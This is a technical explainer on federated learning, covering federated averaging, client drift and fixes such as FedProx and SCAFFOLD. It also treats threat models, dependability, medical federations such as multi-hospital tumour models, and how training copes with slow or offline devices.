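# Federated learning across edge and cloud devices: privacy, heterogeneity and dependability

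## How federated learning works, from phones and sensors to the cloud

Federated learning trains one machine-learning model on data that many separate owners hold, traditionally without copying the data to one place. Each phone, sensor, hospital or bank trains the model for a while on its own records and sends only the changed model to a coordinating computer, which merges the results. Researchers at Google introduced and named the method in 2016. Google and Apple have since used it for phone keyboards, and groups of hospitals and banks have used it on medical records and payment data.

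A *model* here is a program whose output depends on a long list of adjustable numbers, its *weights*. A small model that predicts the next word in a sentence may have five million of them. The *loss* is a single number that measures how far the model's outputs are from the right answers on a set of records, so lower is better. The *gradient* gives, for each weight, how steeply the loss rises as that weight increases. Training repeatedly moves every weight a short step against its gradient, usually using a small random batch of records at a time. This is called stochastic gradient descent. If a weight is 10, its gradient is 4, and the step size (the *learning rate*) is 0.5, the new value is 10 − 0.5 × 4 = 8.

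*Clients* are the machines or organisations that hold data and train on it. The *server* is the machine that coordinates them. A client's *update* is what it sends after training, either gradients or changed weights.

### Why Google wanted it

Phones motivated federated learning. A keyboard predicts better if its model trains on what people really type, but that includes passwords and private messages. *Communication-Efficient Learning of Deep Networks from Decentralized Data* (McMahan, Moore and colleagues, 2016) listed three properties of a suitable problem. Real data from phones should be better for training than the substitutes a company already has (people write differently in chats than on Wikipedia, for example). The data should be private, or large compared with the model. And the right answers should come from ordinary use, as when the next word someone types shows what the keyboard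 should have predicted. The paper appealed to data minimisation, the principle of collecting only what a task needs, which a 2012 White House report on consumer privacy had endorsed.

Parts of the idea were older. Cryptographers had worked on computing with encrypted data since the early 1980s, and speech researchers had already averaged models trained on separate machines, though on no more than 16 in one data centre. The assumptions behind that work do not hold for phones, because one person's records do not represent everyone's, some people produce far more data than others, and connections are slow and often unavailable.

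### Federated averaging

The algorithm that McMahan and colleagues proposed, federated averaging or FedAvg, runs in *rounds*. In each round:

1. The server picks a *cohort*, a random sample of the clients.
2. The server sends every client in the cohort the current weights.
3. Each client trains on its own records, starting from those weights.
4. Each client returns its new weights.
5. The server averages the returned weights, counting each client in proportion to its number of records, and the average becomes the starting point of the next round.

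In symbols, if $S_t$ is the cohort in round $t$, client $k$ has $n_k$ records and returns weights $w_{t+1}^k$, and $n$ is the number of records in the whole cohort, then

$$w_{t+1} = \sum_{k \in S_t} \frac{n_k}{n}\, w_{t+1}^k .$$

In a simple example, a model has a single weight, currently 10, and two clients train it, one with 100 records and one with 300. The gradient is 4 on the first client's data and −4 on the second's, so with a learning rate of 0.5 the clients return 8 and 12. The server averages these values in proportion to record count, giving (100 × 8 + 300 × 12) / 400 = 11. A plain average would give 10, with each record on the smaller client counting three times as much as a record on the larger one.

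Clients can also send the change in the weight instead of the weight itself. Here the changes are −2 and +2, and their weighted average is +1, so the new weight is again 10 + 1 = 11.

With one step per client, the result is the same as if a single machine had taken one step on all 400 records. The gradient over the pooled records is (100 × 4 − 300 × 4) / 400 = −2, so one step gives 10 − 0.5 × (−2) = 11. McMahan and colleagues called this one-step version FedSGD and used it as their baseline. FedAvg lets each client take many steps before it reports. The result then no longer matches exactly, because after the first step the clients compute gradients at different points.

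The extra steps are worth the loss of exactness because communication limits training more than computation does. McMahan and colleagues assumed that a phone uploads at 1 megabyte a second or less and takes part only while charging and on unmetered wi-fi. Its processor can get through the few records it holds quickly, so they had each phone compute more per round to reduce the number of rounds. In one test they divided a standard set of handwritten digits among 100 simulated clients, with 600 images each and ten clients per round. The one-step version needed 626 rounds to reach 99% accuracy. When each client made five passes over its images in batches of ten, or 300 steps a round, training took 20 rounds. The gain shrank when most clients held only two of the ten digits. The one-step version then needed 483 rounds and the 300-step version 229, and some FedAvg settings needed more rounds than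 the one-step version.

In a larger test, closer to keyboard prediction, the researchers grouped 10 million public social-media posts by author into over 500,000 clients. They trained a next-word model of 4.95 million weights with 200 clients per round. FedSGD took 820 rounds to reach an accuracy of 10.5%, and FedAvg took 35. At four bytes per weight, each client uploads about 20 megabytes per round, and all 200 together upload about 4 gigabytes. Total uploads to reach that accuracy are therefore about 3.2 terabytes for FedSGD and under 140 gigabytes for FedAvg.

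When McMahan and colleagues trained two digit-recognition models from different random starting points and averaged their weights, the resulting model performed badly. When both models started from the same point, the average did better on the full training set than either model alone. This is why the server begins every round by sending out one common set of weights. Even then, too much local training can stall or reverse progress, as happened with very many passes over the local data per round on a text-prediction task built from Shakespeare's plays.

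### Three neighbouring methods

Ordinary distributed training also spreads work over many machines, but they sit in one data centre under one owner. The owner can shuffle the records and deal them out evenly, any machine can read any record, and computation is more often the bottleneck than the network. In federated learning the division of the data is a given. Avent, Kairouz and colleagues (2019), in *Advances and Open Problems in Federated Learning*, made this part of the definition: each client's raw data stays where it is, and clients send only updates that are narrowly scoped to the task and meant for immediate aggregation. (A wider definition, which Daly, Eichner and colleagues (2024) proposed in *Federated Learning in Practice*, puts privacy principles in place of a fixed division of labour.)

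Split learning divides a neural network between the client and the server. The client runs the first few layers on its records and sends the intermediate values to the server, which runs the remaining layers and returns the gradients at the split. No client needs to hold the whole model, but the two sides must exchange values throughout training, and those values can reveal a good deal about the records.

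Peer-to-peer learning has no central server. Each client trains briefly, then averages its weights with those of a few neighbours in a network, and the separate copies gradually converge. This removes a single point of failure and a possible bottleneck, though someone still has to choose the model and fix it when it goes wrong. *TechDispatch on Federated Learning* (European Union, 2025) counts this arrangement as a form of federated learning, while Avent and colleagues define federated learning as requiring a central server or service provider.

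### Device, gateway and cloud

Between a sensor and a distant data centre there is often a machine in the middle. It may be a *gateway*, a box on site that connects many small devices to the internet, or an *edge server*, a computer close to the devices, for instance at the roadside or in a factory. Dang, Alfatemi and colleagues (2026), in *Trustworthy Distributed Machine Learning in Cloud-Edge-IoT Systems*, describe the whole as a layered system, and the usual division of labour looks like this:

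| Tier | Computes | Sends | Stores |
|---|---|---|---|
| Device (phone, wearable, sensor) | Training on its own records | Its update, upward | Raw records; the current model, temporarily |
| Gateway or edge server | Filtering, rate control, screening for odd updates | Updates to the cloud; the current model to the devices | Updates waiting for a connection |
| Cloud server | Choice of cohort, averaging, testing | The current model and the training program | The shared model, earlier versions to fall back on, logs |

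Some federations average updates at the gateway first, so the cloud receives one combined update per site. The server does not need to keep individual updates after averaging them, and McMahan and colleagues argued that these updates should be short-lived.

The table assumes that the device can train a model. A vibration sensor on a pump may lack the memory and power to do so, in which case it sends its readings to the gateway, which becomes the client. Raw data then leaves the device but not the factory. "The data stays local" can therefore mean different things in different systems, depending on which machine holds the records and who controls it.

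A middle tier also adds a point of attack, because a gateway that combines the updates of many devices is, according to Dang and colleagues, an attractive target for anyone who wants to poison the training or swap the model. The devices themselves may be poorly patched, battery-powered and within reach of thieves.

### Millions of phones or a handful of hospitals

Avent and colleagues distinguished two kinds of federation. In a *cross-device* federation, the clients are phones or other small devices, up to ten billion of them. Only a fraction are reachable at any time, mostly at night, and the server does not address them individually. The 2019 survey reported that training typically involves 50 to 5,000 devices per round and takes 500 to 10,000 rounds over one to ten days, with at least 5% of the participating devices dropping out of each round. In a *cross-silo* federation, the clients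 are 2 to 100 organisations, or data centres in different regions. They are nearly always online and individually identified, and they can take part in every round and store information between rounds.

Gboard, Google's Android keyboard, is the best-documented cross-device case. *Toward provably private learning from federated data* (Daly, Xiao and colleagues, 2026) gives figures for a Japanese language model trained on phones. Training took 3,000 rounds over 38 days, with 6,500 phones per round. In that time, 35.5 million phones were at some point plugged in, on wi-fi and sufficiently charged, but only 8.5 million of them (24%) contributed. Another 20.5 million never received a task, and 6.5 million received at least one but never finished any. The rounds used 19.5 million contributions in total, so each participating phone contributed a little over twice on average. Google now also trains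 Gboard models in a newer system, where phones upload encrypted records to protected hardware that does the training. This is still a cross-device federation under the wider definition, although the phones no longer compute updates.

The Cancer AI Alliance is a current example of cross-silo federated learning. It joins four American cancer centres: Dana-Farber, Fred Hutch, Memorial Sloan Kettering and Johns Hopkins. Under the plan described in *Johns Hopkins Joins Cancer AI Alliance* (Johns Hopkins Medicine, 2024), each centre keeps its own data, and the alliance sends models to the data and combines the results, with Fred Hutch as coordinator. The platform opened in October 2025 with technical and financial support from companies including Google, Microsoft and NVIDIA, according to Dana-Farber. *Cancer AI Alliance debuts cancer research platform* (Becker's Hospital Review) reported eight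 initial projects using data from more than a million patients. In March 2026, researchers at Fred Hutch were testing whether the platform speeds up their work (Fred Hutch, 2026).

Hospitals have reason to try federated learning because the total number of patients may be large, but their records are scattered across many health systems that cannot easily pool them. *Eleven quick tips for Biomedical Federated Learning* (Boutros, 2026) describes this problem and also lists drawbacks of the approach, including operational complexity, privacy risks, and a model that is unexpectedly more accurate for some groups than for others.

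Federated learning between organisations can be *horizontal*, as it is between phones, or *vertical*. Two hospitals usually hold the same kind of record about different patients, so their learning is horizontal and FedAvg fits it. A bank and a shop in the same town hold different facts about the same customers, so their learning is vertical. In vertical learning, the parties exchange intermediate results instead of whole models and need other algorithms.

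### Who might misbehave

FedAvg as described so far assumes that everyone behaves properly. For instance, the server doesn't check the record counts that clients report. If the client with 100 records in the example claimed 900, the average would be 9 instead of 11.

An *honest-but-curious* (or *semi-honest*) server follows the protocol, but its operator tries to learn about the clients' data from what they send. Without further protection, that operator sees every update in every round. The operator of a *malicious server* may also depart from the protocol, for example by altering the model before sending it out. The operator can also send different clients different models and draw conclusions from how their updates differ, an attack that the threat model of *Setup Once, Secure Always* (2025) includes. A defence that holds against an honest-but-curious server may fail against a malicious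 one, so a privacy claim is hard to assess unless it specifies which kind of server is assumed.

A *malicious client* receives only the models from the rounds it joins, but it can send back anything. The attacker may own the device or have broken into it, and may pose as many clients at once. A *Byzantine client* is any client that may send arbitrary updates, whether through malice or because of a fault. Honest-but-curious clients also exist, and they matter more in cross-silo federations, where the other participants may be competitors.

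An *outsider* takes no part in the training. Outsiders can listen to or tamper with network traffic, and once the model is in use they can query it, for example to find out whether a particular person's record was in the training data. If a company ships the model to hundreds of millions of phones, anyone who takes full control of one phone can read the weights directly.

### Dependability

Some problems in federated learning involve no adversary. Batteries die, networks drop and servers crash. *Basic Concepts and Taxonomy of Dependable and Secure Computing* (Avižienis, Laprie and colleagues, 2004) provides the standard vocabulary for such problems. It defines dependability as the ability to deliver service that users can justifiably trust. Its test for dependability is whether a system can avoid failures that are more frequent or more severe than is acceptable. Dependability has five attributes: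 availability (readiness for correct service), reliability (continuity of correct service), safety (absence of catastrophic consequences for users and the environment), integrity (absence of improper alterations to the system) and maintainability (ability to undergo repairs and changes).

A federation can have some of these attributes without the others. A server that answers every phone promptly but loses its progress in round 2,900 of 3,000 is available but not reliable. A hostile client that shifts the model's weights destroys its integrity, even if every round finishes on time. Confidentiality is an attribute of security rather than dependability, although the two share availability and integrity, so a dependable system may still leak data.

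Dependability researchers distinguish a *fault* (a cause, such as a bad memory chip in a phone), an *error* (the wrong state that follows, such as a corrupted weight in the average) and a *failure* (when users get wrong service, here bad predictions). Much of the engineering in federated learning aims to stop faults in single clients from becoming failures of the shared model.

### Three claims

The case for federated learning rests on three claims, each of which needs qualification. One is that it protects privacy. McMahan and colleagues argued that an update never contains more information than the records used to compute it and generally contains much less, but they granted that clients must still trust the server to some extent. The European Union's bulletin warns against assuming that the updates or the finished model count as anonymous.

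Another claim is that federated learning copes with clients that differ in their data (*statistical heterogeneity*) and in their computing power, memory, network, battery and availability (*system heterogeneity*). The 2016 experiments support the claim about statistical heterogeneity, in simulations with a fixed set of clients. The Gboard figures, in which three in four available phones contributed nothing, illustrate the problem of system heterogeneity.

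The third claim is that training continues when parts of the system fail or act maliciously. A server can drop slow phones and finish the round without them. But McMahan and colleagues treat clients that never respond or send corrupted updates as outside the scope of their paper, and Avent and colleagues note that the server itself is potentially a single point of failure.

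## When clients hold different kinds of data

FedAvg's weighted average works best when each client's records resemble a random sample of all clients' records, but they rarely do. Two people type different things into the same keyboard, and a children's hospital scans different patients from a cancer centre. *Statistical heterogeneity* means that the clients' data follow different probability distributions. Many researchers call such data "non-IID", short for "not independent and identically distributed".

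Its effects are easiest to see from the quantity that federated training tries to make as small as possible:

$$f(w) = \sum_{k=1}^{N} p_k f_k(w), \qquad p_k \ge 0, \quad \sum_{k=1}^{N} p_k = 1 .$$

Here $f_k(w)$ is the average loss of a model with parameters $w$ on client $k$'s data, $N$ is the number of clients, and $p_k$ is the weight given to client $k$'s loss. Li, Sahu and colleagues (2018), in *Federated Optimization in Heterogeneous Networks*, set $p_k$ to $n_k/n$, so that every record counts equally, as in FedAvg. Karimireddy, Kale and colleagues (2019), in *SCAFFOLD*, gave every client the same weight. Both choices would lead to the same model if all clients had the same data. When their data differ, the choice determines which clients' errors count most. If clients are weighted by record count, a hospital with 50 of a federation's 5,000 patients has a weight of 1% in the objective,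 however badly the model fits those patients.

### Four kinds of difference

Let $x$ be an input, such as a scan or the words typed so far, and $y$ the right answer, such as the outline of a tumour or the next word. Dang and colleagues classify heterogeneity by which part of the data differs between clients.

- Label skew is a difference in how common each answer is. One hospital treats mostly brain tumours and another mostly strokes. The test in which McMahan and colleagues gave most clients only two of the ten digits is an extreme case.
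- Feature skew is a difference in the inputs, while the right answer for any given input stays the same. Two hospitals may see the same kind of tumour but own scanners that produce images of different brightness.
- Concept shift is a difference in the right answer for the same input. Radiologists at one hospital may include the swelling around a tumour in its outline, while those at another leave it out.
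- Quantity skew is a difference in the number of records. One person types fifty messages a year and another fifty thousand.

Real federations usually have several of these differences at once, and the differences can change with time and place. Concept shift is the hardest to deal with because no shared model can be right for both hospitals unless the input reveals which hospital it came from. Under the other three, the same rule links inputs to answers for every client, so a good enough shared model could in principle serve them all.

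### Client drift

Differing data also interfere with the training itself. Suppose that two clients, A and B, have equal shares and train a model with a single weight. A's loss is $\tfrac12 w^2$, which is lowest at 0, and B's is $2(w-1)^2$, which is lowest at 1. The objective is the average of the two,

$$f(w) = \tfrac14 w^2 + (w-1)^2 .$$

Its gradient is $2.5w - 2$, so the joint optimum is $w = 0.8$. This is closer to B's optimum than to A's because B's loss has four times the curvature of A's.

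Suppose the learning rate is 0.1. A's gradient is $w$, so each of A's steps multiplies the weight by 0.9. B's gradient is $4(w-1)$, so each of B's steps multiplies the distance to 1 by 0.6. If the server starts a round at 0.8 and each client takes one step, A returns 0.72 and B returns 0.88. Their average is 0.80, so the model stays at the optimum. If each client takes ten steps, A returns 0.28 and B returns 0.999. Their average is 0.64, which is worse than the starting weight. The next round ends at 0.61, and the model settles near 0.60.

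For any number of local steps $K$, one round turns $w$ into

$$\tfrac12\left[\,0.9^K w + 1 - 0.6^K(1-w)\,\right],$$

and the weight that this formula leaves unchanged is

$$w_K = \frac{1-0.6^K}{2-0.9^K-0.6^K} .$$

This gives 0.80 for one step, 0.77 for two, 0.69 for five and 0.60 for ten. As the number of steps grows, the result approaches 0.5, the midpoint between the two clients' own optima. The loss at 0.60 is about 24% higher than at 0.80.

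In a single step, each client moves the weight in proportion to its gradient, so the steepness of B's loss counts in full. Over ten steps, B nearly reaches its own optimum and stops there, while A keeps moving towards 0. The server then averages the two resulting weights, which do not reflect how steep each client's loss was.

Karimireddy and colleagues call this *client drift*. They proved that it slows FedAvg even when every client takes part in every round and computes exact gradients, so neither larger cohorts nor larger batches remove it. Smaller steps reduce the drift but slow progress. With a learning rate of 0.01 and ten local steps, the example settles at 0.78, but each round closes 22% of the remaining gap, compared with 25% for a single step at a rate of 0.1. The clients therefore do ten times the computation of the single-step method without saving any communication.

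Clients with different optima do not always cause drift. If B's loss were $\tfrac12(w-1)^2$, as steep as A's, the joint optimum would be 0.5, and FedAvg would converge to exactly that value with any number of local steps.

### Keeping the clients together

FedProx, the method that Li and colleagues proposed, adds a penalty for moving away from the model that the client received. In round $t$, client $k$ minimises

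$$f_k(w) + \frac{\mu}{2}\lVert w - w^t\rVert^2$$

instead of $f_k(w)$, where $w^t$ is the current shared model and $\mu$ sets the strength of the penalty. FedProx also accepts unfinished work from slow devices, where FedAvg would drop them. With $\mu = 0$ and the same amount of ordinary training on every device, it is FedAvg again.

In the example, if both clients fully minimise their penalised losses, the model settles at $4(1+\mu)/(8+5\mu)$, which is 0.62 for $\mu = 1$ and 0.76 for $\mu = 10$. A stronger penalty brings the model closer to 0.8 but makes it move less in each round. FedProx therefore depends on finding a suitable $\mu$ and on the shared model being a sensible reference point for the clients.

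SCAFFOLD, the method of Karimireddy and colleagues, estimates the drift and subtracts it. Each client $i$ keeps a correction term $c_i$, an estimate of its own gradient, and the server keeps $c$, an estimate of the average gradient over all clients. Starting from the shared model $x$, the client takes steps of the form

$$y_i \leftarrow y_i - \eta\,\bigl(g_i(y_i) - c_i + c\bigr),$$

where $y_i$ is the client's copy of the model, $g_i$ its gradient and $\eta$ the learning rate. After $K$ steps it updates its correction:

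$$c_i \leftarrow c_i - c + \frac{1}{K\eta}(x - y_i) .$$

The new $c_i$ is the average of the uncorrected gradients from the steps just taken. The client sends the changes in $y_i$ and $c_i$ to the server, which averages the changes in $y_i$ and uses the changes in $c_i$ to update $c$.

At the joint optimum of 0.8, A's gradient is 0.8 and B's is −0.8, so the correct terms are $c_A = 0.8$, $c_B = -0.8$ and $c = 0$. Both corrected gradients are zero, so neither client moves, however many steps it takes. *Scaffold with Stochastic Gradients* (2025) uses this property to define the ideal correction.

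Karimireddy and colleagues proved that SCAFFOLD converges however much the clients' data differ. The method assumes that clients can store their corrections between rounds, and it doubles the traffic in both directions. Hospitals can manage both, but phones usually can't. In the Gboard run described earlier, participating phones contributed a little over twice each on average in 3,000 rounds, so most corrections would be missing or hundreds of rounds old.

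Server-side optimisers change how the server applies the average update, without changing how clients train. FedAvg adds the average to the model unchanged. *Safeguarding biomedical AI*, a 2026 review of privacy technology in medicine, includes FedAdam and FedYogi, which treat the average as if it were a gradient, combine it with earlier updates and scale it separately for each weight. Clients don't need to store anything between rounds, which suits phones.

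In a simple version, A and B take ten steps with a small learning rate of 0.01, and the server triples the average change before applying it. The model now settles at 0.78 and gets there about as fast as FedAvg got to 0.60. But if A and B take ten steps with a learning rate of 0.1, the average change the server receives is zero at 0.60, so no rescaling can move the model on to 0.8.

| Method, starting from a weight of 0 | Weight after four rounds | Settles at |
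|---|---|---|
| FedAvg, one step of 0.1 | 0.55 | 0.80 |
| FedAvg, ten steps of 0.1 | 0.60 | 0.60 |
| FedProx, $\mu = 1$, full local minimisation | 0.61 | 0.62 |
| FedProx, $\mu = 10$, full local minimisation | 0.43 | 0.76 |
| Ten steps of 0.01, server triples the average change | 0.77 | 0.78 |
| SCAFFOLD, ten steps of 0.1 | 0.78 | 0.80 |

### One model each

These methods all look for a single best model, whereas personalisation gives each client its own. The simplest way is to train a shared model and then let every client continue training it for a few steps on its own records. Other methods keep some layers of a neural network private and share the rest, or group similar clients and train one model per group.

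At the joint optimum in the example, A's loss is 0.32 and B's is 0.08. If each client then personalises the model with five more local steps at a step size of 0.1, A's model moves to 0.47 and B's to 0.98, and their losses fall to 0.11 and almost zero. This is also the natural way to handle concept shift. Personalisation assumes that each client has enough records to adapt a model without memorising them, and that its future records will resemble its past ones. Clients with few records benefit least, although they often most need help from others.

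A shared model can perform well on average and still serve some clients badly. *Federated Learning* (2026), a survey, therefore recommends measuring performance for the worst-served client, the spread in performance between clients, and the gap between shared and personalised models.

### When plain averaging is good enough

Karimireddy and colleagues compared the methods on EMNIST, a set of handwritten characters, which they divided among 100 clients. They assigned some of the images at random and the rest in order of label. Similarity is the percentage assigned at random, so at 0% each client holds only a few different characters, and at 100% all clients hold the same mixture. Twenty clients took part in each round. The table shows how many rounds a simple classifier needed to reach 50% accuracy.

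| Method | Passes over local data per round | 0% similar | 10% similar | 100% similar |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One step on all local data | 1 | 317 | 365 | 416 |
| FedAvg | 1 | 258 | 74 | 83 |
| FedAvg | 20 | over 1,000 | 18 | 4 |
| FedProx | 1 | over 1,000 | 979 | 459 |
| FedProx | 20 | over 1,000 | 916 | 351 |
| SCAFFOLD | 1 | 77 | 62 | 60 |
| SCAFFOLD | 20 | 266 | 11 | 4 |

When clients held identical mixtures of data, FedAvg was slower than SCAFFOLD with one pass over the local data (83 rounds against 60). It matched SCAFFOLD with five or twenty passes and was one round faster with ten (six against seven). Distributing only a tenth of the images at random cut FedAvg's rounds from over 1,000 to 18. On fully sorted data, extra local work hurt FedAvg badly, as the two-client example would suggest, and SCAFFOLD did better with one pass than with twenty. A small neural network narrowed the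 differences, reaching 78.7% accuracy with FedAvg and 80.1% with SCAFFOLD after 1,000 rounds on fully sorted data.

FedProx looks poor in Karimireddy and colleagues' results, but they fixed its penalty weight $\mu$ at 1 and noted that tuning it could help. Li and colleagues reported that FedProx was on average 22 percentage points more accurate than FedAvg in very heterogeneous federations. As they describe it, FedAvg discards the work of devices that don't finish in time, so FedProx can gain from keeping that work as well as from its penalty. Neither result is enough to choose a method for a new problem.

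### How experiments imitate differing data

Few researchers have access to thousands of real clients, so most simulate them by splitting an existing dataset. They usually draw each client's class proportions from a Dirichlet distribution, a probability distribution over lists of fractions that add up to 1, and give the client records to match. A smaller value of the parameter $\alpha$ makes the data more skewed. With ten classes, each class makes up 10% of a client's data on average, but the standard deviation of that share is 21 percentage points at $\alpha = 0.1$, 9 points at $\alpha = 1$ and 1 point at $\alpha = 100$. At $\alpha = 0.1$ a typical client has most of its records in two or three classes, while at $\alpha = 100$ all clients have nearly the same mix of classes.

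(Some researchers divide $\alpha$ among the classes. Their $\alpha = 1$ with ten classes is the 0.1 above, so two papers can report the same number for very different data.)

Dirichlet partitions are easy to create and reproduce, and they let researchers vary the skew while holding everything else fixed. But they produce only label skew and sometimes quantity skew. Every client's images of a given character come from the same pool, with the same pens, scanner and labelling rules. The partitions therefore don't simulate hospitals that use older scanners or mark tumour boundaries differently. The sorted EMNIST data have the same limitation, so the table above provides evidence about label skew but little about differences between scanners.

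Some datasets come with natural divisions. FEMNIST groups handwritten characters by writer, and the Shakespeare dataset groups lines by speaking role. Dang and colleagues advise researchers to report how they divided the data and to measure how much the clients differ, for example with the earth mover's distance. This is the least amount of probability, weighted by how far it moves, that must be moved to turn one client's distribution into another's.

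### Seventy-one hospitals and one brain tumour

Hospitals are a hard test for federated learning because their data differ in many ways at once. A well-known early example involves glioblastoma, an aggressive brain cancer that affects about 3 people in 100,000. In *Federated learning enables big data for rare cancer boundary detection*, Pati, Baid and colleagues (2022) trained a model to outline tumours on MRI scans from 6,314 patients at 71 sites on six continents.

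The researchers first trained a model on 231 public cases from 16 sites, then a second on 2,471 cases from 35 sites, and finally one on all 71 sites. Each site kept a fifth of its cases for testing, and six further sites took no part in training. The researchers scored the models by the Dice coefficient, which is twice the area shared by the model's outline and the expert's, divided by the sum of the two areas. A perfect match scores 1.

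The public model scored 0.62 on the tumour core, the part that matters to surgeons. The final model scored 33% higher, or about 0.82, on the sites' own test cases. It also scored 27% higher on the part of the tumour that takes up contrast dye and 16% higher on the whole tumour, although the paper's abstract gives 23% for the whole tumour. At hospitals that had taken no part in training, the gains were 27% for the core, 15% for the dye-enhanced part and 16% for the whole tumour.

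These improvements are large, but the comparison is with a model trained on only 231 cases, so they show the value of the extra data that federation provided. Going from 35 sites to 71 more than doubled the number of cases but brought no statistically significant gain, perhaps because the 35-site model's results already differed from experts' results no more than experts' results differ from one another. When the four largest sites each trained a model alone, starting from the public model, the combined predictions of those four models were not significantly worse than the federation's.

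Site 48 had faulty outlines in its data, in effect an accidental concept shift. The shared model scored far below average there throughout training, while its performance elsewhere did not suffer. The researchers noticed only the worst labelling errors during training, and found the subtler ones afterwards by looking for sites with unusually low scores. But a low local score can also mean that a site has correct labels and unusual patients. Such a site has other disadvantages too. Defences against malicious clients may reject its legitimate updates, and differential privacy may reduce accuracy more there than at other sites. If it leaves, the federation loses its rare cases.

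### Medical federations in 2025 and 2026

Researchers have since applied the method to other diseases and tasks. Models still struggle at hospitals whose scanners and patients differ from those in the training data, according to *Towards fair decentralized benchmarking of healthcare AI algorithms*, a 2025 report on a tumour-outlining competition.

*An international multi-centre study to develop and validate federated learning-based prognostic models* (Theophanous, Lønne and colleagues, 2026) covers anal cancer, which accounts for about 0.3% of cancers. Fourteen centres with 1,428 patients trained three models to predict survival, control of the tumour at its original site, and freedom from distant spread. Two other centres with 277 patients tested the models.

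The average tumour volume was 23.9 cubic centimetres at one centre and 120.5 at another, and three-year survival ranged from 75% to 97% across the centres. The researchers measured accuracy by the c-index, the chance that a model correctly predicts which of two patients will have the event first (0.5 is no better than guessing). They compared the federated models with models trained only on Centre 2's 210 patients.

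| c-index at the two outside centres | Centre 2 alone | Federated |
|---|---|---|
| Survival | 0.60 | 0.72 |
| Control at the original site | 0.70 | 0.75 |
| Freedom from distant spread | 0.62 | 0.79 |

The advantage is clear for two outcomes and modest for the third, though Centre 2 is only one possible comparison. The researchers also trained models on thirteen centres and tested them on the fourteenth, repeating this for each centre. The average c-indices were 0.67, 0.69 and 0.66, at most 0.03 below those of the models trained on all fourteen.

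The models were Cox regressions, a standard statistical method for survival times. They had few enough coefficients that the centres could exchange results at every iteration, which avoided client drift. In theory the procedure gives the same answer as pooling the records. Theophanous and colleagues dealt with heterogeneity mostly before training began, by agreeing on definitions for every variable and leaving out those that many centres had not recorded, including HIV status.

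Federation did not remove biases in the records. Radiation dose was not linked to outcome in the models, contrary to earlier studies. This may be because doctors give higher doses to patients with more advanced disease, a bias that pooling the records in one database would not have removed either.

Researchers are also using federated learning to train more complex image models. According to idw's *Föderiertes Lernen* (2026), an October press release, a team at the Karlsruhe Institute of Technology trained models across hospitals to produce synthetic CT images of the head and neck from other scans. The synthetic images could replace some CT scans in radiotherapy planning and spare patients the X-rays.

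For a hospital deciding whether to join, accuracy on its own patients matters more than average accuracy. Theophanous and colleagues publish each centre's c-index in a supplement, but their headline figures weight centres by size, so a centre with 30 patients would account for about 2% of the average. *Eleven quick tips for Biomedical Federated Learning*, a guide by Ellrott, Boutros and colleagues, warns that adding sites may not improve a model. Differences in equipment and procedure can cancel the benefit of more data, and an event that occurs once or twice at each site remains rare in every site's training, even if it is common across the federation. The guide recommends a regular audit that measures accuracy for each site and patient group, with confidence intervals. The audit should flag sites that contribute rare cases but get poor results, and stop updates from being combined when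 the gaps exceed a limit agreed in advance.

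## When devices are slow, busy or offline

System heterogeneity, the differences in clients' hardware, connections and availability, can occur without differences in their data, and vice versa. For example, two hospitals with similar patients may have servers that differ in age by ten years, and two people with identical phones may write in different languages.

Uneven availability skews training when the clients that are easiest to reach hold different data from the rest. *Towards Federated Learning at Scale* (Bonawitz, Eichner and colleagues, 2019) describes Google's training system for Android phones. The number of participating phones in a mostly American population varied by a factor of four over 24 hours, because phones tend to be idle and charging at night. A worldwide model trained mainly during the American night would therefore learn mainly from Americans.

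If client $k$ has weight $p_k$ in the objective and takes part with probability $q_k$, training minimises roughly $\sum_k p_k q_k f_k(w)$ instead of $\sum_k p_k f_k(w)$. This shift is called *participation bias*. The two clients in the previous section have a joint optimum of 0.8, but if B takes part three times as often as A, the model settles near 0.92, even with a single small step per round. A's loss rises from 0.32 to 0.43, and B's falls from 0.08 to 0.01. Reducing client drift does not remove this bias, because the bias comes from the changed objective.

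### Rounds with a deadline

In Google's system, a phone trains only when it is idle, charging and on an unmetered network such as wi-fi, and it stops as soon as one of these conditions fails. Eligible phones check in with the server, which runs each round in three phases.

1. Selection: the server accepts phones until it has its target number, typically a few hundred, or runs out of time. In the second case it starts anyway if it has enough phones, and otherwise gives up. It tells the phones it turns away when to try again.
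2. Configuration: the server sends the accepted phones the model and the training program.
3. Reporting: the server adds up the updates as they arrive. If enough phones report before the deadline, it changes the model and ignores latecomers. If too few do, it abandons the round and the model stays as it was.

A server that waited for every phone would rarely finish a round. If each of 100 phones independently reports on time with probability 0.99, all of them do so in only 37% of rounds (0.99¹⁰⁰). Bonawitz and colleagues saw between 6% and 10% of phones drop out. At a 10% dropout rate, all 100 would report in about one round in 38,000.

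Google's remedy was *over-selection*, in which the server invites 130% of the devices it needs and closes the round once enough have reported. If a round needs 100 phones and the server invites 130, the round almost always succeeds at a 10% drop-out rate and succeeds about 84% of the time at a 20% rate.

Over-selection also deals with *stragglers*, phones that finish late. *Papaya* (Huba, Nguyen and colleagues, 2021) describes the system Meta built for its own apps. Training times varied by a factor of more than 100 across phones, and a round that waited for all of its 1,000 phones lasted on average 21 times as long as a single phone's training.

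However, over-selection drops the slowest phones, and in Meta's system these were often the ones with the most training data. Huba and colleagues trained a next-word model on a population of nearly 100 million Android phones and measured its perplexity, which is lower when the model predicts text better. A million updates took 131 hours without over-selection and 19 hours with it. But after those updates, perplexity for phones at the 99th percentile of data volume was 47.8 without over-selection and 73.2 with it. The people who typed most had contributed most to the model without over-selection, and they lost most of the model's benefit when it was used.

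Eligibility rules can bias a model in the same way. Bonawitz and colleagues noted that in some countries most people rarely have an unmetered connection, and that Google trained only on phones with recent Android versions and at least 2 GB of memory. They relied on live comparisons of the finished model with the old one to detect any harm, and had found none so far. Such comparisons could easily miss a model that is worse only for a small group.

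### Training without rounds

Larger rounds bring diminishing returns. When Huba and colleagues doubled the number of phones training at once from 1,300 to 2,600, training time fell by only 17% while communication rose by 73%. The extra updates make each average more accurate, but the server still changes the model only once per round.

*Asynchronous* training abandons rounds. Its simplest form, FedAsync, changes the model every time an update arrives. Nguyen, Rabbat and colleagues (2021), in *Federated Learning with Buffered Asynchronous Aggregation*, proposed a compromise, FedBuff, which Papaya uses:

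1. The server keeps a fixed number of phones training at any time, its *concurrency*. When one finishes or drops out, another takes its place.
2. Each phone downloads the latest version of the model, trains on its own data and sends back the change.
3. The server adds the change to a buffer.
4. When the buffer holds $K$ changes, the server applies their average to the model, empties the buffer and starts the next version.

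A slow phone may send an update computed from an old version of the model. The update's *staleness* $\tau$ is the number of versions the server has produced since that one. FedBuff multiplies each update by $1/\sqrt{1+\tau}$, so an update that is 3 versions old counts half as much as a fresh one, and one that is 99 versions old counts a tenth as much.

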